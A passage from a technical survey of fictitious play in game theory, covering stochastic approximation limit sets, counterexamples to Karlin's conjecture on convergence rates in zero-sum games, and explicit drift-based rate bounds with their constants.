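Benaïm and Hirsch show that, with probability one, the limit points of average play form a compact, connected set that solutions of the equation neither enter nor leave. This set contains no smaller attractor, meaning a closed part that draws in all solutions starting near it within the set. So if one limit point lies in the basin of an attractor, all of them lie in that attractor. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) gives the general theory.

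An equivalent description uses chains. An ε-chain follows a solution for at least one unit of time, jumps to a state less than ε away, follows the solution from there for at least one unit, and so on. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, some ε-chain leads from it back to itself. The theorem implies that average play converges to a connected part of the chain recurrent set.

Hofbauer and Sandholm use a flow on a circle to show why this notion is needed. The state moves clockwise everywhere except at one rest point at the top. Every solution converges to the rest point, including one that starts just past it and travels almost all the way round. But a jump shorter than ε can carry the state past the rest point and start another circuit, so every state on the circle is chain recurrent. The theorem therefore allows average play either to converge to the rest point or to circle forever.

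Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that a random process with this expected motion visits every part of the circle infinitely often, but whether it does depends on how fast the flow approaches the rest point. Suppose the angle θ changes at the smooth rate 1 − cos θ. A solution that leaves the bottom of the circle is still about 2/s short of the rest point at the top after s units of time. If play passes the bottom at round 1,000, it is about 0.29 radians short at round one million. If ξ has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of all later remainders has a standard deviation of only 0.001. With probability one, play therefore completes only finitely many circuits and then converges to the rest point.

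If the speed near the rest point at the top is proportional to the distance from it, the remaining distance falls like 1/t, which is less than the random shift of order 1/√t. Play then moves past the rest point repeatedly, and each circuit roughly cubes the total number of rounds played.

### When a strict Lyapunov function is not enough

A strict Lyapunov function L rules out the circle flow for the same reason that it rules out periodic orbits, but it does not rule out every flow of this kind. In one example, every state on the left half of a circle is a rest point, and states on the right half move down from the top to the bottom. Height is a strict Lyapunov function because it falls along every solution that moves. Yet a chain can follow the flow down the right half and then return to the top in tiny jumps along the left half, where the flow does not move it. All states on the right are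 therefore chain recurrent, although none of them is a rest point.

Such a climb is possible only if the values of L at rest points fill a whole interval. Suppose L takes the value c at no rest point. A state with L = c must move, so every state with L ≤ c has L < c one unit of time later. By compactness, L is then at most c − d for some fixed d > 0, so jumps that raise L by less than d cannot bring a chain back above c. If a state x moves, L falls from L(x) to a lower value during the first unit of time. If L takes some value c between these two at no rest point, chains with short enough jumps can never return to x, so x is not chain recurrent.

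In zero-sum games and games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, the perturbed dynamic has one rest point, so L takes only one value at rest and the argument applies directly. Potential games can have many rest points, even curves of them, and Hofbauer and Sandholm give two ways to rule out an interval of L values at these points.

One way to ensure that the values of Π at the rest points contain no interval is to assume smoothness. The rest points are exactly the points where the gradient of Π, the potential minus the players' costs, is zero along the state space. By Sard's theorem, if a function on an N-dimensional space has N continuous derivatives, the values it takes at such points have total length zero, so they contain no interval. Here N is the sum of nᵢ − 1 over the players. Two players with three actions each have N = 4, so their costs need four continuous derivatives.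 Softmax costs have derivatives of every order. The argument needs some such assumption, because in 1935 Hassler Whitney constructed a function on the plane that has one continuous derivative and varies along a curve on which its gradient is zero.

The other way is to assume that every rest point is hyperbolic. Hyperbolic rest points are isolated, and a compact state space can contain only finitely many of them, so L takes finitely many values at them. The two-player coordination game with softmax choice violates this assumption at η = 1, where one eigenvalue is zero, but Sard's theorem still applies.

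### Convergence with probability one

These steps give the first three parts of Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem on stochastic fictitious play. In a symmetric two-player game with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, the averages in the one-population version converge with probability one to the only rest point. The same holds for the standard version in two-player zero-sum games. In a potential game with any number of players, if the distributions of the shocks are smooth enough, the limit points form a connected set of rest points. Hofbauer and Sandholm assume hyperbolic rest points and a dynamic with two continuous derivatives for the earlier result on convergence to a single stable rest point. The theorem's fourth part covers supermodular games.

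Because the smoothed best responses are continuous, the players' choice probabilities converge along with the averages.

The exclusion of unstable rest points relies on a theorem that Robin Pemantle proved in 1990. It requires random choices to push the averages in every direction by an amount that does not vanish. Hofbauer and Sandholm bound the average push in any given direction from below by

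2m^(p+1) / (n√p)

where p is the number of players, n is the number of actions of one of them, and m is the smallest probability that any player gives to any action at any state. In the coordination game with η = 0.1, m is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. That is sufficient for a theorem about infinitely many rounds, but it gives no useful estimate of how long play can linger near an unstable point.

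If there are several stable rest points, the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that if every combination of actions always has positive probability, average play converges to each attractor with positive probability. Play can therefore settle near an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. Even when the averages converge, every combination of actions occurs infinitely often.

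### Three numbers in the proof without shocks

Plain fictitious play has no remainders, but its mean dynamic is a differential inclusion, whose solutions can branch at ties. Hofbauer and Sorin transfer their zero-sum theorem to discrete rounds with an argument that shows where information about convergence speed is lost. For any distance ε, they find three numbers.

1. A horizon T such that every solution of the best response dynamic is within ε of equilibrium after T units of time, wherever it starts. In finite zero-sum games the distance falls like e^(−s), so e^T is at most a constant divided by ε.
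2. A tolerance δ. Consider a path whose players best-respond to a state up to δ away from the true one, with an error of up to δ in the response. For small enough δ, such a path stays within ε of some true solution for T units of time.
3. A starting round N. Join the averages by straight lines. Between rounds t and t+1, the path moves towards a best response to the average at round t, which lies at most D/(t+1) away, where D is the diameter of the state space. From about round D/δ on, the path therefore stays within the tolerance. After another T units of time it is within 2ε of equilibrium.

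Since T units of rescaled time multiply the number of rounds by e^T, this gives

N ≈ (D/δ) · e^T

Everything on the right is explicit except δ. Hofbauer and Sorin take its existence from a general result on differential inclusions, which is proved by contradiction. If no δ worked, there would be paths with smaller and smaller errors that each stray more than ε from every true solution. These paths move at bounded speed, so by compactness a subsequence converges. Its limit is a true solution, which contradicts the paths straying more than ε from every true solution. The proof doesn't construct δ, so we can't tell from it whether δ is ε/10 or e^(−1/ε).

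If δ were proportional to ε, N would be proportional to 1/ε², so the distance would fall like 1/√t. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the Nash gap falls like t^(−1/3), so reaching a distance ε takes at least a constant times 1/ε³ rounds. If that pattern persists, δ in that game is at most a constant multiple of ε².

Hofbauer and Sorin also give a shorter proof that doesn't need the three numbers. By compactness, every limit point of discrete play lies on a solution of the best response dynamic that stays among the limit points for all past and future time. In a zero-sum game, for every σ > 0, the Nash gap along such a solution was at least e^σ times its current size σ units of time ago. Since the gap is bounded, it must be zero. The proof is elegant but gives no convergence rate.

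### What an explicit version costs

With payoff shocks, the perturbed dynamic is smooth, and we can replace the compactness argument by a calculation. Let L now denote the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which F magnifies a difference between two states. Two solutions can separate at a rate of at most L times their distance. Grönwall's inequality turns this into a bound for a path with errors. If the errors add up to at most K over a stretch of length T, the path ends at most

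K e^(LT)

away from the true solution. For a stretch that starts at round t, K is of order 1/√t. To keep the path within δ of the solution, we therefore need t of order e^(2LT)/δ², and the stretch ends at round

e^((2L+1)T) / δ²

The Lipschitz constant L grows as the noise level η shrinks, because the smoothed best response becomes steeper. In matching pennies with softmax choice, L is at most 1 + 1/η. Suppose we want the solution's regularised gap to fall to a tenth of its initial value, which takes time T = ln 10, and want play to stay within 0.01 of the solution until then.

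| Noise level η | L | Rounds that the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁹ |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10¹¹ |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10²⁷ |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10²⁰⁷ |

In the differential equation itself, ten times as many rounds are enough at every noise level. The bound on the Nash gap at a rest point is proportional to η, so guaranteeing a gap of ε requires η proportional to ε. The exponent 2L + 1 then grows like 1/ε.

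The same factor appears in bounds on probabilities. Benaïm and Faure state that, once t exceeds 2/(Bδ²), the probability of straying more than δ from the solution within the next T units is at most a multiple of exp(−Bδ²t). They leave the constant B unspecified, but deriving the bound from Grönwall's inequality gives a B of order e^(−2LT).

Grönwall's inequality gives a pessimistic bound because it allows for errors that always grow as fast as L permits. In zero-sum games, a better method is to bound the expected decrease in the regularised gap in each round, which avoids both the compactness argument and the exponential factor.

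### Steps that do not shrink

Geometric fictitious play gives more weight to recent rounds. Each round multiplies the weight of the past by a factor ρ < 1, so the steps never fall below 1 − ρ. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that in zero-sum games play eventually stays within ε of equilibrium if ρ is close enough to 1, although in general play does not converge to equilibrium. Their proof takes the same δ from the same compactness argument, so it gives no bound on how close to 1 ρ must be. *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) treats the effect of discretisation on attractors and chain recurrent sets more generally.

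Steps also have a fixed size in the population models, where one person's switch changes the state by 1/N in a population of N people. Hofbauer and Sandholm distinguish convergence over finite and infinite periods. Over any long but finite period, a large enough population follows the differential equation and stays near its rest points. Over an infinite period, it visits every state infinitely often, so we can only ask where it spends most of its time. On the circle with one rest point, a large population goes round forever but spends almost all its time near the top, where it hardly moves.

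### The rate near a stable rest point

Close to a stable rest point we can calculate the speed, because F is nearly linear there. Consider a single direction in which the differential equation shrinks deviations like e^(−λs), so that −λ is the real part of an eigenvalue. The deviation y of average play then follows

y(t+1) = y(t) + (1/(t+1)) · (−λ y(t) + ξ(t+1))

The initial deviation shrinks like t^(−λ). The remainder from round k enters with size 1/k, and by round t it has shrunk by a further factor of (k/t)^λ. If ξ has variance σ², the variance of y is about

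σ² t^(−2λ) Σ_{k≤t} k^(2λ−2)

There are three cases:

- If λ > 1/2, the variance is about σ²/((2λ − 1)t), so the typical deviation falls like 1/√t. Recent remainders dominate, and a larger λ improves only the constant.
- If λ = 1/2, the typical deviation falls like √(ln t / t).
- If λ < 1/2, the sum over k stays finite and the deviation falls like t^(−λ). The remainders of the early rounds then matter at all later times.

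Hofbauer and Hopkins showed that every eigenvalue has real part −1 in zero-sum games. Therefore λ = 1, and the fluctuations fall like 1/√t. In matching pennies with softmax choice, a and b each have a standard deviation of about 1/√t around zero at every noise level, the same as if both players tossed fair coins. The average Nash gap is then about 1.6/√t, whereas in the differential equation it eventually falls like 1/t. The linear approximation requires the deviations to be small compared with η, so it applies only once t is much larger than 1/η². For η = 0.01, that means far more than 10,000 rounds.

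Games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy can have larger values of λ. In rock-paper-scissors with b = 2, c = 1 and η = 0.1, λ is about 2.7, but repeated play still approaches the centre only at a rate of 1/√t. The variance of play is about 4.3 times smaller than if everyone chose at random.

In coordination games, λ can be close to zero. The table shows the slowest direction at the stable rest points of the two-player game with payoffs of 1 when the players agree and −1 when they differ.

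| Noise level η | Stable rest points | λ | Typical deviation | More rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | players mostly agree | 0.83 | t^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| 0.9 | players lean the same way | 0.20 | t^(−0.20) | 35 times |
| 1.25 | even mixture | 0.20 | t^(−0.20) | 32 times |
| 2 | even mixture | 0.50 | √(ln t / t) | slightly over 4 times |
| 4 | even mixture | 0.75 | t^(−0.5) | 4 times |

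For η between about 0.73 and 2, decay is slower than 1/√t, and at η = 1 it is slower than any power of t.

These rates apply only once play is near the rest point and stays there. The limit set theorem guarantees that this eventually happens, but the round at which it happens is random and the theorem doesn't bound it. For zero-sum games, the Grönwall argument gives the enormous bounds in the table above. For potential games, there is no general bound on how long even the differential equation takes to come near a stable rest point.

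## How slowly fictitious play can converge in zero-sum games

Harris proved that the Nash gap of continuous-time fictitious play in a zero-sum game falls like 1/t. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, discrete steps make fictitious play slower than this, contrary to Harris's 1998 claim that play in rounds would converge equally fast. The slowdown depends on the game. In 2026, researchers showed that for every exponent γ > 0, there is a zero-sum game in which the gap falls more slowly than t^(−γ). The results below concern play without payoff shocks.

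### Overshooting at a switch

Give each row a score, equal to what it would have earned in total against the column player's past choices, and let h be the highest score. Each column also has a score, equal to what the row player would have earned in total if the column player had always chosen it. Let l be the lowest of these. Then

t × Nash gap = h − l

Suppose the players choose row i and column j, and the row player earns a. Row i had the highest score and gains a, so the new h is at least h + a. Column j had the lowest score and also gains a, so the new l is at most l + a. Therefore h − l, which is t times the gap, can never fall.

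If the row i and column j played in a round are still best responses after it, t times the gap stays the same, so the gap itself is multiplied by exactly t/(t+1), as in continuous time. If another row has overtaken i, t times the gap rises by that row's lead over i. The row was not ahead before the round, so its lead is at most the largest difference between two payoffs. This rise does not happen in continuous time, because players switch at the exact moment of a tie.

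The speed of convergence therefore depends on how often players switch actions. The gap falls almost like 1/t if they switch rarely, but the overshoots can add up much faster if the number of rounds between switches stays bounded.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, if both players start the same way and break ties the same way, they make the same choice in every round. Then l = −h, and the gap is 2h/t. The table shows play when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

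| Run | Action | Rounds in the run | Total rounds t | Scores of rock, paper, scissors | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 6 | Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

In each round one action would have won, one lost and one tied, so the three scores always add to zero. When the players switch from rock to paper, both of those scores are close to h, so the score for scissors is near −2h. Scissors gains one point per round against paper, so it needs about 3h rounds to catch up.

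The highest score rises by one at two of every three switches. At the third, from scissors to rock, the players switch as soon as the scores tie, because rock comes first in their order. After n runs, h is about 2n/3. The runs last 1, 3, 5, ... rounds, so t = n². The gap is therefore about

2 × (2n/3) / n² = 4/(3√t)

It reaches 0.01 after about 17,800 rounds. In continuous time, starting from the same first round, it would take 200.

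### Robinson's bound and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's 1951 convergence proof is by induction on the size of the game. It assumes that every game with one fewer row or column reaches a gap of ε/2 within τ rounds, and divides play into blocks of τ rounds.

- If some row or column is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, and t times the gap grows by at most ετ/2.
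- If every row and column is a best response at some point in the block, each player's scores must be close together. Then t times the gap is at most 4aτ at the end of the block, where a is the largest payoff in absolute value.

Counting from the last block of the second type, t times the gap is at most 4aτ + εt/2. The gap is therefore at most ε from about round 8aτ/ε on. Each extra row or column thus multiplies the number of rounds by at most a constant divided by ε. A game with m rows and n columns has m + n − 2 more of them than a game with one row and one column, where the gap is always zero. The gap therefore falls at least as fast as

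t^(−1/(m+n−2))

In 1958, Harold Shapiro published an upper bound on the gap between fictitious play and equilibrium after t rounds. The bound shrinks like 1/√t when each player has two actions, but only like t^(−1/18) when each has ten, so halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is 1/√t in all zero-sum games. Many other learning algorithms converge at this rate, and simulations also supported the conjecture. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, the largest gap among 100 games with random ten-by-ten payoffs stays within a constant multiple of 1/√t.

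### A slow path through ties

In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample, a game of hide and seek, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin’s Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. A hider and a seeker each choose one of n places, and the hider pays the seeker 1 if they choose the same one. The seeker's best response is the place where the hider has been most often, and the hider's best response is the place where the seeker has looked least. So t times the gap, which we can call g, is the hider's highest count minus the seeker's lowest.

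With three places, when the seeker has looked in each equally often and the hider has used place 3 most, play goes through two stages.

1. The seeker keeps looking in place 3. The hider chooses places 1 and 2 until all three of the hider's counts are equal. This takes 3g rounds and leaves g unchanged.
2. Both players use only places 1 and 2 until the seeker's counts are equal again, which takes 6g rounds. In this time they follow a slow path of the two-place game, whose gap falls like 1/√t, so g rises by a multiple of √g.

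Thus g grows by about √g every 9g rounds, a rate proportional to 1/√g per round. So g grows like t^(2/3), and the gap falls like t^(−1/3). With four places, the second stage follows the three-place path, and so on, so for n places the gap falls like t^(−1/n).

The path is valid because a tied player may choose any best response. But the players must break ties differently at different times, solely to prolong the process. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguish two versions of Karlin's conjecture. The strong version, which they refute, allows arbitrary tie-breaking. In the weak version, players break ties by a consistent rule or at random.

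### Games with the conjectured rate

The weak conjecture holds for hide and seek. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* proves this for the more general game in which the prize a_i for a match depends on the place i, and each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. After an initial phase, play follows a pattern in which both players choose the same place for a while, then the hider moves to a new place, and later the seeker follows. Each such move raises t times the gap by at most twice the largest prize, and takes a number of rounds that grows in proportion to t times the gap, as in rock-paper-scissors. The gap is therefore at most 8/√t times the largest prize.

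When all prizes are equal, the gap can't fall faster than 1/√t either. A switch avoids overshoot only if the player prefers the new place to the old one when the two tie. If a fixed order of the n places breaks ties, at most n − 1 such switches can happen in a row, so overshoots keep occurring.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the 1/√t bound for rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions arranged in a ring. Each action beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. Both players must start the same way and use the same tie-breaking rule, which can be any rule. After t times the gap first rises, the players cycle through the actions in a fixed order, which makes it possible to bound the length of each run.

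A tie-breaking rule can also make play converge much faster than the bound. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that under one fixed rule in the game with equal stakes, the gap is at most a constant divided by t. For example, suppose there are three actions, and at every tie the players switch to the action that beats their current one. After the opening, every run lasts three rounds, the highest score never exceeds 1, and the gap is 2/t.

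### A slow game without ties

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) refuted the weak conjecture with a game that has ten actions per player and no ties after the first round. One action is used only in the first round, when both players choose it to create the scores that the construction needs. The other nine form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, which affect one another's scores.

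Wang's game keeps runs short even when the highest score, h, is large. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, runs last about 3h rounds, so h grows more and more slowly. In the kth stage of Wang's game, the players use one copy of rock-paper-scissors for about 108k² rounds. They follow the path of the ordinary game from about round 36k² to round 144k², and h rises by about 4k. They then switch to the next copy, whose scores start at the new level of h, but with differences among them that match a much earlier point on the path, where runs are short. Without this restart, runs would last about 3h rounds at the new level of h.

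After k stages, h is about 2k² and t is about 36k³, so the gap 2h/t is about 1/(9k), or 0.37 t^(−1/3).

### Slower than any given power

Wang's result left open whether fictitious play could converge more slowly than t^(−1/3) without ties. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that it can. For every integer k ≥ 2, the paper constructs a symmetric zero-sum game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k), up to constant factors. Both players start with a specified action, and every later best response is unique.

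Each game contains the previous one as a block with unchanged payoffs. The first step starts from rock-paper-scissors, with initial scores chosen so that the qth cycle has runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds and raises the highest score by one. Adding seven actions then makes the players repeat the following phases.

1. In phase q, the players go through cycles q to 2q − 1 of rock-paper-scissors. This takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises the highest score by q.
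2. An endpoint action detects the end of the last cycle. It earns what rock earns, plus 1 against scissors and minus 1 against paper. Every cycle has one more round of scissors than of paper, so the endpoint action gains exactly one point on rock per cycle. It starts slightly less than q points behind rock, so it takes the lead only after q cycles. The players choose it once, which lifts the first of six reset actions to the top.
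3. The players use the six reset actions in a fixed order. The first three lower the scores of all the older actions, and the last three raise them again, to a point where the differences among rock, paper and scissors are right for cycle q + 1. The reset takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and leaves the highest score unchanged.

The next phase can then cover cycles q + 1 to 2q + 1, starting from a higher level. Each phase lasts on the order of q² rounds and raises the highest score by about q. After q phases, the highest score is of order q² and the number of rounds is of order q³, so the gap falls like t^(−1/3).

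The whole game can now replace rock-paper-scissors in the next step. Going from the rate t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) requires one endpoint action and 2(k+1) reset actions. When the construction is complete, one more action, used only in the first round, sets the initial scores and removes all ties.

The payoffs of the reset actions are hard to choose. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a reset action's payoff against rock is the negative of rock's payoff against it, so the same numbers must restore the older scores during the reset and keep the reset actions from taking the lead too early during the cycles. They must also work for every q, even though the runs get longer as q grows. The run lengths are polynomials in q of degree k, which have k + 1 coefficients, so each of the two groups has k + 1 reset actions. Abernethy and colleagues do not claim that this number is necessary. They also found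 a game with seven actions and a rate of t^(−1/3).

They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and formalised it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A team at Google obtained a similar result, also with AI.

| k | Actions per player | Rate of the gap | More rounds needed to halve it | Robinson's bound for this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
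| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times | t^(−1/6) |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times | t^(−1/20) |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times | t^(−1/38) |
| 5 | 31 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times | t^(−1/60) |
| 10 | 116 | t^(−1/10) | 1,024 times | t^(−1/230) |

### What a general proof can no longer provide

For any exponent γ > 0, choosing k above 1/γ gives a game whose gap falls more slowly than t^(−γ). So no proof can establish a rate t^(−γ) with one fixed γ for discrete play in all zero-sum games, even if the constant in front may depend on the game. A rate can still hold for all these games if its exponent depends on the number of actions, as in Robinson's bound.

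The differential equation converges at the same rate in all these games, so the differences in rate come entirely from the step to discrete rounds. In Hofbauer and Sorin's argument with three numbers, these differences must come from the tolerance δ, the only number that the proof does not make explicit. In the game with rate t^(−1/k), δ can be at most a constant multiple of ε^(k−1), so no single power of ε works for all games.

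The slow rates are a poor guide to play over realistic periods. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap in the eleven-action game eventually follows 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ t^(−1/3). But for about the first 10¹⁵ rounds, t times the gap hardly grows from its initial value of 2, so the gap stays close to 2/t, as in continuous time, and falls to around 10⁻¹⁵. For k = 4, the first phase alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues attribute these numbers to cautious parameter choices and do not claim that slow games need them. In Wang's game the slow rate appears much earlier. The game's largest payoff is about 80, so after scaling the gap is about 0.0046 t^(−1/3), which exceeds 2/t from about round 9,000 on.

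Abernethy and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is how the worst rate depends on the number of actions n when players break ties by a fixed rule. The exponent is about 1/√n in their games and 1/(2n − 2) in Robinson's bound for n actions per player. They ask whether some family of games has an exponent proportional to 1/n, which would match Robinson's exponent up to a constant factor. The second question is which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate of 1/√t. So far we have this guarantee only for particular classes, such as the hide-and-seek and ring games above.

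### Convergence to a set but not to a point

If a zero-sum game has many equilibria, the averages approach the set of equilibria but may keep moving within it forever. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in some games they must keep moving. One example has the following payoffs to the row player.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
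| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player can limit the row player's payoff to 1/4 by always choosing column 3, and this is the column player's only equilibrium strategy. Let p be the share of rounds in which the row player has chosen row 1. Choosing row 1 with probability p is an equilibrium strategy for every p between 1/4 and 3/4.

While p is strictly inside this range, the column player chooses column 3. Both rows earn the same payoff against column 3, so the row with the higher score stays ahead, and the row player keeps choosing that row until p leaves the range. If p rises above 3/4, the column player switches to column 2, against which only row 2 earns a payoff, and within a few rounds the row player switches to row 2. Both players move at the same time, so the column player still chooses column 2 in the round when the row player switches. Row 2 therefore has a strict lead when p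 re-enters the range, and the row player keeps choosing it until p falls below 1/4.

If the players start with row 1 and column 3 and break ties in favour of the lower number, p reverses direction at 0.200 in round 10, 0.765 in round 34, 0.245 in round 106 and 0.752 in round 322. The round number roughly triples from one reversal to the next. The gap tends to zero, but p does not converge.

Moon proves that this happens under every tie-breaking rule if four conditions hold:

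- No action is strictly dominated, meaning that no other action is better against everything the opponent can do.
- One player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive volume.
- All of these strategies use every action.
- That player's average starts outside the set, as it does when the player has no prior beliefs.

The inertia in the example rules out convergence to a point inside the set. Near a boundary point, the opponent sometimes departs from the equilibrium action, and these departures never give all of the player's actions the same payoff. The scores of the actions therefore drift apart, so the player cannot keep using every action, which convergence to that point would require.

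Zero-sum games with randomly drawn real payoffs almost always have a single equilibrium, so the result concerns special games, such as those with whole-number payoffs. Stochastic fictitious play with fixed-size shocks avoids the problem because its mean dynamic has only one rest point in every zero-sum game.

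## Explicit rates that have been proved, and their constants

We can prove a rate for repeated play by showing that a Lyapunov function falls on average from each round to the next, whichever solution of the differential equation play is near. Researchers call this a drift argument, and it does not require play to follow one particular solution.

### One round at a time

Suppose that a Lyapunov function L satisfies dL/ds ≤ −L, and that in each round the state moves by βv. Here β is the step size and v is a random direction whose expected value is the velocity in the differential equation. If the second derivative of L is at most M in every direction, Taylor's theorem gives

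E[L(new)] ≤ (1 − β) L(old) + ½Mβ² E|v|²

The first term comes from the decay inequality, and the second accounts for the discrete step and the randomness. With a fixed β, L shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to Mβ. If β decreases over time, the floor falls too.

The difficulty is M. The softmax cost has second derivative η/xₐ, so the regularised gap curves without limit as a probability goes to zero. Faizal and colleagues avoid this by leaving the costs of the current strategies out of the gap, which gives

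J = W₁(Ay) + W₂(−xA)

J is never smaller than the Nash gap. Along the perturbed best response dynamic, dJ/ds ≤ −J + 2η ln m, where m is the number of actions of the player who has more. The curvature of J is at most of order 1/η, even where some probabilities are zero. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and players see each other's current mixed strategies, Faizal and colleagues show that the Nash gap reaches ε after on the order of m³/ε² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

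The same function gives a rate for stochastic fictitious play, in which players see only actions. After round t, each average moves 1/(t+1) of the way towards the latest action, which changes the payoff of any action by at most 2/(t+1). The second derivative of W is the variance of these changes under the softmax probabilities, divided by η. For both players together, the second-order term is therefore at most 4/(η(t+1)²), and

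E[J(t+1)] ≤ (1 − 1/(t+1)) E[J(t)] + 2η ln m/(t+1) + 4/(η(t+1)²)

Multiplying by t+1 and adding up the rounds gives

E[Nash gap] ≤ J(1)/t + 2η ln m + 4 ln t/(ηt)

In matching pennies with η = 0.01, the expected gap is below 0.024 after 530,000 rounds. The Grönwall argument required 10²⁰⁷ rounds at this noise level.

If the players know the number of rounds t in advance, they can choose η to make the last two terms equal. The expected gap is then at most about √(32 ln m · ln t / t) plus the small first term. With two actions and a million rounds, the square root is 0.018. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate Karlin conjectured for plain fictitious play. It holds in every zero-sum game, including those in which plain fictitious play is far slower.

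The calculation extends to networks of two-person games in which all payoffs sum to zero, which the literature calls zero-sum polymatrix games. Let J be the sum of the Wᵢ over all N players. The cross terms cancel as before. If each player's total payoff lies between −1 and 1, then

E[Nash gap] ≤ J(1)/t + η Σᵢ ln nᵢ + 2N ln t/(ηt)

Every term grows at most linearly in N, so the bound on the average gain per player does not depend on network size.

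### Players who see only their own payoffs

The players above know their payoff matrix and observe what the opponent does. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved a rate for players who observe only the payoff they receive. Leslie and Collins introduced a version of the learning rule in 2003 and showed that it converges, but did not give a rate.

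Each player keeps a mixed strategy x, which starts out uniform, and an estimate qₐ of the payoff of each action, which starts at zero. A round has three steps:

1. The strategy x moves a fraction β of the way towards the softmax choice for the estimates q.
2. The player draws an action a from x and receives a payoff u.
3. The estimate qₐ moves a fraction α of the way towards u. The other estimates stay the same.

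The ratio c = β/α must be small, because the payoffs that a player is estimating change whenever the opponent's strategy does.

Let G be the expected regularised gap and Q the expected squared error of all the estimates. In the later version of their analysis, Chen and colleagues prove one drift inequality for each:

G(new) ≤ (1 − β/2) G + (ℓα/4) Q + 2Mβ²

Q(new) ≤ (1 − ℓα/2) Q + (β/4) G + 16α²

Here ℓ is the smallest probability that a player can ever give to an action, and M = η/ℓ + m²/η bounds the curvature of the regularised gap when all probabilities are at least ℓ. The gap falls more slowly when the estimates are poor, and the estimates get worse when the strategies move quickly. Neither inequality gives a rate alone, but adding them leaves

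G + Q (new) ≤ (1 − β/4)(G + Q) + 2Mβ² + 16α²

With steps β/(k+h) and α/(k+h) in round k, where β is above 4 and h keeps the first steps small, the expected regularised gap after K rounds is at most

B (h/(K+h))^(β/4) + (64e·Mβ + 512e·α/c)/(K+h)

where B = 4 + 2η ln m + 2m. This is the O(1/K) bound. Ordinary averaging corresponds to β = 1. The larger β compensates for the factor 1/4 in the drift inequality by giving recent rounds more weight.

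### What the constants amount to

The estimates always lie between −1 and 1, so softmax choice gives every action a probability of at least

ℓ = 1/((m − 1) exp(2/η) + 1)

For m = 2 and η = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The proof needs ℓ because an action that a player rarely chooses has an estimate that rarely improves. It also requires

c ≤ min{ηℓ³/32, ℓη³/(128m²)}

One factor of ℓ comes from the slow improvement of the estimates. The other two come from the softmax cost, whose gradient changes so steeply near zero probability that small estimation errors can greatly affect the gap. At η = 0.1, c is at most 2.7 × 10⁻²⁹. Since α cannot exceed 1, a player's strategy may then move at most this fraction of the way to its target in any round.

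The table shows what the bound requires in a game with two actions per player and β just above 4. The last column is the regularised gap plus the smoothing bias 2η ln 2.

| Noise level η | Smallest probability ℓ | Largest ratio c | Rounds for a regularised gap of 0.1 | Guaranteed Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.79 |
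| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 7 × 10⁶¹ | 0.24 |

The rest point is close to a Nash equilibrium only when η is small, but the constants grow exponentially in 1/η. To guarantee a Nash gap of ε, Chen and colleagues set η = ε/(4 ln m). For two actions and ε = 0.1, this choice gives a bound of about 10¹⁵⁵ rounds, and no other choice of η brings it below 10⁸⁰.

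### Adding exploration

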